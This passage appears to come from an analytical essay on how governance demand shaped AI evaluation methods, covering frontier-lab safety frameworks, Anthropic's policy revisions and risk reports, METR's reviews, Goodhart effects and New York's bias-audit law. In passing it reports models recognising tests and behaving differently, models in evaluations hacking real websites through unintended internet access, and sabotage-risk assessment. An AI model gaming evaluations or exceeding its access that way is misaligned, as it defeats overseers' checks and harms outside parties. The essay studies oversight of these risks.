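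A company that chooses its own testers can also decide what they see and whether anyone acts on their findings. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI promises outside evaluation only if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". A customer who tries an early version mainly wants to know whether it works, but a safety tester may need a version with fewer safeguards, enough time to study it and some assurance that a bad result could delay the release. Companies have little commercial reason to offer that assurance, so governance demand probably matters more for the tester's authority than for whether outside testing happens at all.

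Tests that use classified information are the clearest case of work a company cannot do alone. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks out of its main categories in 2025, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. The company can test whether its model refuses to help with weapons, but to judge whether the model's advice would work, someone has to compare it with classified information. OpenAI said it would consult national security officials about how best to assess these risks.

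This shows that a government has to take part, but not quite that governance demand is necessary. An intelligence agency might test a commercial model to find out what foreign governments could learn from it, without intending to restrict its release. Its motive would then be closer to that of an organisation founded to measure risk. However, a developer would have less reason to cooperate with such a test unless it had promised to act on dangerous results or expected the government to do so. Officials may never publish the methods, so outsiders also have little evidence about which motive led to them.

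Biology has a milder version of the same problem, since some details of a test could help an attacker. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that developers give such details to an independent organisation, such as a government AI institute, and include its statement in their public report. Academic reviewers sometimes handle confidential data similarly, but they do not usually need a security clearance.

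### Safety cases and reporting standards

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British regulators of nuclear power and offshore oil required safety cases long before AI developers wrote them, so the idea did not originate in AI governance. Regulation in other industries did much to establish it, which partly supports the broader claim that official decisions produce methods.

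An evaluation result is only one part of a safety case. Barnett and Thiergart want the case to also include the assumptions behind the result, so that a reader can see why a model's failure on a proxy task is supposed to mean that the model is safe. Without that argument, they say, evaluators should not draw conclusions about a model's abilities beyond the specific tests they ran.

OpenAI's framework splits this work between two reports. The Capabilities Report gives the test results and anything that should affect how people interpret them. If the model crosses a threshold, a Safeguards Report explains how severe harm could still occur, what prevents it and how much risk remains. An internal safety group reviews both reports and advises the company's leaders, who make the final decision.

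These documents would have little purpose if nobody had to decide whether to release a model. They also show a method spreading from one framework to another. OpenAI wrote that its two reports parallel those in Anthropic's updated policy, and that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria for choosing which risks to track. Advocates of if-then commitments had predicted this kind of copying.

Reporting standards have a more mixed origin. McCaslin, Alaga and their co-authors developed *STREAM (ChemBio)* with advice from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society. They were responding to weak reporting of the tests that safety frameworks, promises to the White House and the EU's Code of Practice call for, but they drew on medical reporting standards, checklists for machine learning papers and the model card, a format for describing a model.

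Much of the standard could have come from an academic journal. That part covers how many questions a test contains, how graders scored the answers, which model the testers used and how uncertain the results are. Other requirements concern the decision to release a model. Developers should state what result would rule a dangerous capability in or out, what evidence would show their conclusion to be wrong and how long they had to interpret the results before release. A regulator has a reason to ask about that time that a journal editor lacks, because a team that receives its results the night before a launch can hardly act on them.

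The first version of STREAM covers benchmarks in chemistry and biology, with only preliminary guidance on uplift trials. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* tries to fill that gap. It notes that organisations disagree about what uplift means. The UK AI Security Institute uses the word for help with harmful tasks, while researchers at RAND use it for any improvement in human performance. OpenAI has sometimes used it for the difference between one version of a model and the next. Academics would eventually have had to agree on a definition to combine their results, but governments and companies have a more immediate need for one, because they cannot judge two models against the same threshold if the testers measured different things.

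### A verdict on each method

The verdicts below concern what would probably have happened without governance demand, so the confidence levels are judgments and not calculations.

| Method | Verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds based on threat models | Governance demand was probably necessary for pass marks aimed at catastrophic harm. Researchers would have built many of the tasks anyway. | Moderate, because insurers or courts might eventually have prompted something similar |
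| Tests meant to rule out a capability | Governance demand brought strong elicitation and safety margins into use sooner and made them more common. Most of the techniques already existed. | Moderate, because organisations such as METR wanted the same tests for their own reasons |
| Uplift trials | Governance demand did not create the method. It probably brought large trials of weapons-related skills forward. | High that other fields would have supplied the method; moderate on timing |
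| Outside testing before release | Commercial practice would have supplied ordinary outside testing. Tests that use nuclear secrets need a government. | High that a government is needed for the secret tests; low on whether it would run them without a decision to make |
| Safety cases and reporting standards | AI developers and researchers borrowed them from other fields. Governance demand brought them into AI sooner and added questions about release decisions. | High on the borrowing; moderate on timing |

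## Whether high stakes improved the measurements or distorted them

A developer that has to act on a test result has a reason to measure carefully, but also a reason to prefer some results to others. Anthropic provides the best evidence of how these pressures affect measurement, because it operated under its own policy for two and a half years and then published an account of what had gone well and badly.

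### Anthropic's review of its own policy

When Anthropic announced the third version of its policy in February 2026, it listed what it had originally hoped to achieve. It wanted its own staff to treat safeguards as a condition of releasing a model, and it wanted rivals to adopt similar policies. It also hoped that when a model reached a capability threshold, the test results would persuade other companies and governments that the danger was real. It expected to be working with governments on safeguards by the time models needed ones too demanding for a single company.

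Anthropic judged that the first two hopes had largely come true. To meet its ASL-3 standard, it built increasingly accurate classifiers, which screen users' requests and the model's answers for material about chemical and biological weapons. It found that it could meet the standard at a reasonable cost. Other developers adopted similar frameworks, and some added their own classifiers for biological weapons.

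The test results mostly fell short of what was hoped. In biology, for example, Anthropic could tell that some models were close to a threshold but not whether they had crossed it. It added the safeguards anyway, as a precaution, but found that its uncertainty left it with a weak case for asking the rest of the industry to act.

Better classifiers are evidence that a commitment can make a company build safeguards, but only weak evidence on whether it can make a company measure danger more accurately. Anthropic's tests may have improved between 2023 and 2026, but the models improved too, so the tests could still have fallen further behind them.

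Even the success with safeguards was less complete than it seemed in February. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in August that its biological classifiers had not covered contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic did not notice the gap for eleven months, although its policy had focused on this safeguard more than any other.

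Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains the clearest evidence about methods, in the list of past changes at its end. The first version required a comprehensive assessment every three months. In October 2024, Anthropic changed this to every six months of accumulated improvements, or sooner if a model's effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with better training methods) grew fourfold. It explained that the three-month schedule had forced teams to run frequent evaluations rather than run more comprehensive tests and improve their methods. In this case, governance demand held back the more thorough testing and better methods that its defenders expect it to encourage.

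Anthropic also dropped a rule that tests should leave a sixfold buffer between a model and a threshold, because it did not think anyone could say with confidence how large the buffer should be. It stopped relying on tests chosen in advance, since its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Anthropic made these corrections about a year after the first version, so it learned from practice, as Karnofsky had predicted, but much of what it learned was that its rules had required more precision than the tests could provide.

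### Pressure to find nothing

On the same day, Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, published a separate account of the company's preparations for its higher thresholds. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of them, the old policy would have required it to pause or slow down unilaterally, which Karnofsky thought would badly damage the company and do the public little good. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the relevant capabilities, or that the safeguards would be strong enough in time. He did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

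Karnofsky's admission that his company's risk assessments were under pressure is fairly credible, because employees rarely gain by saying so. He was, however, arguing for removing the rule that caused the pressure, which gave him some reason to emphasise the harm. His assurance that the decisions were still reasonable is harder to accept without evidence, because he helped advise on them and outsiders cannot examine most of what the company knew.

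Karnofsky concluded that a public goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable. He compared this to running five kilometres, where someone trying to beat their personal record will run faster than someone trying to beat the world record. Making models resist jailbreaks about weapons was difficult, but staff in many departments could see what they had to do. People generally understood the higher safeguards to require protecting model weights from state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that protection by then without stopping or drastically slowing development. Staff could gamble on unlikely solutions or make small improvements and hope the deadline moved.

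A few goals at one company are weak evidence for a general rule, but Anthropic's decisions fit it. In May 2025, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. It accepted an unwelcome conclusion on incomplete evidence when the response was manageable, but rewrote the policy when the response might have been a pause. Apollo Research had expected developers facing costly delays to challenge the tests. Anthropic instead left the tests alone and removed the consequence, which had the same effect on anyone who had counted on a bad result to stop development.

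Karnofsky was more positive about public risk assessment. He thought that when models did better on dangerous capability evaluations, companies had acknowledged greater risk and invested more in safeguards, instead of just writing new tests. He also worked on the report Anthropic published when it activated its ASL-3 safeguards. Writing it made staff gather information from across the company, which showed them where their case was weakest. Later, when someone proposed an exemption or a change to the classifiers, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain it in the next update.

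Karnofsky therefore wanted to keep the public explanation and drop the automatic penalty. The old policy required staff to argue either that a model was below a threshold or that its safeguards were adequate, whereas the new one has them describe whatever level of risk they find. He expects this to make honesty easier, and he is probably right, but that complicates the argument that using immature tests in real decisions will improve them. If assessments become more honest when less depends on them, raising the stakes could make them worse, though lowering the stakes also weakens a company's reason to pay for better tests.

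### A threshold that proved hard to define

Anthropic also kept changing what it was trying to measure. It added a threshold for automated AI research in October 2024, split it in two in March 2025 and revised it again in February, April and July 2026.

In the July version, a model can cross the threshold in two ways. It could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Alternatively, AI progress could reach double its normal rate, for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research. Anthropic gives an example in which computing power and training efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year:

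3 × 3 = 9

Double the rate means two years of progress in one:

9 × 9 = 81

Effective compute would therefore have to grow 81-fold in a year. The July revision covered the case where AI speeds up research while something else, such as a chip shortage, slows it down. Suppose progress would have fallen to threefold a year without AI, but AI brings it back to ninefold. AI has doubled the rate, because ninefold progress would otherwise have taken two years, but overall progress is no faster than before. Anthropic decided this would not cross the threshold, since the trend might well continue without accelerating.

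That is a reasonable argument, and Anthropic admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". It is still uncomfortable for a company to settle such a question about its own models as they approach the threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August report, the blogger thezvi (2026) wrote that he now takes such documents seriously but not literally. He expects a developer to change a threshold or ignore the result if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to respond to an obviously dangerous model even if it technically stays below the threshold. He accepts that rules sometimes need loosening, but thinks the bar for doing so should be much higher than it is, especially when a decision is pending.

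### What the first reports and reviews showed

Anthropic meant two parts of its new policy to make these judgments easier to check. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining how its models' capabilities, the ways they could cause harm and its safeguards fit together. It also plans to have outsiders review these reports and publish their criticisms.

Anthropic had practised with a pilot report in 2025, giving METR and an internal team the passages it had redacted from the public version and asking both whether the redactions were appropriate (Anthropic, 2025). METR thought the exercise came much closer to the scrutiny it wanted, but warned that it had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust. A developer could therefore have gamed the review if it had wanted to.

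The first full report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), appeared in February. Its section on automated research concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) shows that the underlying measurement had become weak. Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

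The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was that this was unlikely, defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 1%. If all 16 employees had put it at 40%, the survey would have shown unanimous agreement that the model was below the threshold.

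Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted these five, but not the employees whose answers had implied less risk. It reported that the five had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It also reported that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question. In a summary of its original review, METR (2026) described Anthropic as having counted a missing response as a negative one.

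The wording may also have influenced the answers. Employees were told in the survey's introduction that Anthropic would use it to help rule the higher safety level in or out, and one table covered abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR found no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, though METR had seen only summaries of the follow-up conversations. Even without bad faith, each of these wording choices made a reassuring result slightly more likely, and the company had a strong interest in that result.

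METR also objected to the reasoning that the risk is low if a model cannot replace researchers. AI systems might run all the experiments while people still chose the direction of research, which could greatly speed up AI progress without fully automating it.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, based on its own tests of the model and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report. The review therefore shows that Anthropic published a conclusion its evidence could not support, and that readers without METR's access would not have known about the missing response. It doesn't show that pressure led Anthropic to the wrong answer.

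The review also led to corrections. METR expected Anthropic to revise its account of the survey, and wrote a second version of its review to match. METR also recommended adding an answer option for probabilities below 1%, surveying more people and using neutral wording. These are ordinary improvements in survey method, prompted by a risk assessment that outsiders could read. This is some of the best evidence for the defenders' reply, though the improvements depended on a tester whose incentives differed from the company's.

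METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) was more favourable. It covers a separate report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. METR, which had received an unredacted version of that report, found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places.

Anthropic kept considerable control over the early reviews. METR reviewed the section on automated research under an agreement that let the company veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and a veto would have been embarrassing because it had allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way. Under the July policy, formal reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and may publish anything except confidential information.

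However, the policy requires such a review only if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and also leaves out information an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. Anthropic decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can request a review at any time, but thezvi noted that it did not request one for the August report.

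### The August report

The second Risk Report was 186 pages long and covered February to July 2026. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted that the ratings for two of the four risk categories had worsened, though neither rose above "low". One was the risk from misaligned AI systems (those that might pursue goals their developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings, which Anthropic had previously rated "very low". Anthropic kept its rating for automated research at "low" but was less confident in it, because models had saturated its best task-based tests.

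The remaining measurements were inconsistent. thezvi compared two results for an unreleased model called Model 2. On a general index of capability, it was only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of normal progress. On a measure of how well models could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, while the company's two strongest earlier models scored 54.8% and 50.3%. He guessed that the index underestimated Model 2, perhaps because Anthropic had built the model for internal work. Someone who saw only the index would have missed the larger improvement in the skill that mattered most.

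He was pleasantly surprised that Anthropic had disclosed so many of its mistakes, which fits Karnofsky's expectation that reports become more candid when bad news has no automatic penalty. But Anthropic also had little to lose by being candid, because raising a rating from "very low" to "low" did not oblige it to pause anything. The report therefore does not show how Anthropic would describe a risk it thought was high.

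Regular reporting also did not prevent faults in the tests themselves. As thezvi pointed out, models in some of Anthropic's evaluations had unintended access to the internet and hacked real websites in three cases. Anthropic found out only when it reviewed old records after OpenAI's security failures.

Outsiders' access has not steadily improved either. When METR assessed four companies in the spring, it could state that none had withheld further information important to its conclusions, except where its report noted otherwise. But Anthropic redacted parts of METR's October assessment, so the public received less evidence about AI's role in the company's research as the subject became more important.

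### Measures that become targets

Anthropic's experience is an example of a general problem. In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that once people know how they are assessed, they start to pursue the measure instead of what it was supposed to track. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, by Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, argues that this makes all measurement of AI unstable. A school can teach to the test, and programmers paid by the line write long, repetitive code. AI developers can go further by using benchmark results directly to train a model. Some models can also recognise a test and behave differently.

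Gasser and colleagues cite Volkswagen as an example of deliberate cheating. Its engineers wrote software that detected an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test was over. An AI developer could do something similar, but Gasser and colleagues worry more that a model might learn to do it without anyone intending it to. If so, replacing each failed test with a harder one only delays the problem.

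They are right that a better test will not permanently solve the problem, but they overstate how directly models adapt. A model can learn to exploit a test only after a developer trains it on that test or something similar. Keeping the questions private makes this harder, but a model can still recognise the general appearance of a test.

Their best evidence also comes from outside governance. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4's training data contained parts of several standard benchmarks, and Meta's Llama 2 had similar problems. No safety framework depended on those scores. SWE-bench became contaminated in the same way. Measures therefore become less reliable under commercial and academic pressure as well as under regulation, so this decline is not by itself an argument against using tests in governance.

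Commercial pressure usually pushes scores up, but rivals, customers and academics can test a public model and gain from exposing inflated claims. Pressure from a capability threshold usually pushes scores down, and few outsiders have the access or knowledge to check them. Gasser and colleagues do not compare the size of the two distortions, and it may be impossible to do so in general. But an error in a secret safety test will probably last longer than one on a public leaderboard, and its consequences could be much worse.

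They propose that every major evaluation framework should expire unless someone shows that it still works, and that several evaluators with different incentives should use several measures. They also want regulators to check whether a test still measures what it was meant to measure, and to look for warning signs such as sudden saturation. They compare the current situation to that of the Hubble Space Telescope, which NASA launched in 1990 with a mirror that was the wrong shape by just over two microns. Engineers had tested the mirror before launch, but their instruments were badly calibrated and they made no effective independent check. Nobody had tried to game that test, so independent checks are valuable even when everyone is honest.

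### A law that fixed the metric

New York City requires a different kind of AI evaluation by law. Under Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to choose people for jobs or promotions must have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the tools.

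The city specified the measure. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates what share of each group it selects, then divides this by the share for the most successful group. If a tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is:

0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75

The auditor repeats this for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations of sex and race. The law sets no pass mark, but under a common rule of thumb in American discrimination cases, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign.

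A fixed formula makes audits easier to compare but limits what they can reveal. A tool that chose candidates at random would have ratios close to one but would be useless for finding good employees. The required calculation also omits age and disability, so an employer can comply fully without learning whether the tool is unfair to older applicants.

For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for the required documents from 391 employers after the law took effect. Only 18 employers (4.6%) had posted audit reports, and 13 (3.3%) had posted notices for candidates. Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8.

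These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. The law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and employers have a lot of discretion to decide whether theirs qualify. Someone who finds no audit on a company's website cannot tell whether the company uses no such tool, has decided that the law does not cover its tool, or is ignoring the law.

The same discretion could explain the good results. Suppose ten employers commission audits, and four get ratios below 0.8. If those four decide that the law does not cover their tools, the public sees only the six audits with ratios of 0.8 or higher. Each published figure could be accurate, but together they would make the tools look fairer as a group than they are. Wright and colleagues could not establish how often this happened. Some employers may also have improved their tools, or bought fairer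 ones, before publishing.

The law made audits compulsory, which created demand for them and brought some results into public view. But the city's fixed formula gave auditors little reason to develop a better measure, and because of the employers' discretion, nobody could tell how representative the published results were.

### When stakes should help

High stakes are most likely to improve a measurement when the tester does not gain from a particular result. METR criticised Anthropic's survey in part because METR had no product waiting for release. New York also required auditors to be independent, but this helped little when employers never published an audit. Testers also need access to the evidence, the right to publish unwelcome findings, and a way to find out what the company has not submitted.

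The measure also has to be revisable. Anthropic could abandon a testing schedule that crowded out better work, while New York's auditors have to keep calculating the same ratio. But if the company under test can change the measure whenever a result is inconvenient, it has another way to choose the result. An outside body could approve changes, or the company could announce them before anyone tests the next model. If testers find a fault afterwards, they could publish the result under both the old and new rules to show how much the change mattered.

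The hardest condition to meet is that the tested party cannot choose the outcome. A developer can influence the outcome by deciding which employees to question again, which models a rule covers or which evidence outsiders may publish. Independent testers can limit these choices, but a voluntary policy leaves the final decision with the company. Regulators can remove more of these choices. The European AI Office, for example, is paying contractors to develop private tests and can evaluate models itself. It would still need to revise those tests as models learn to recognise them, and to let someone outside the office check whether the tests work.
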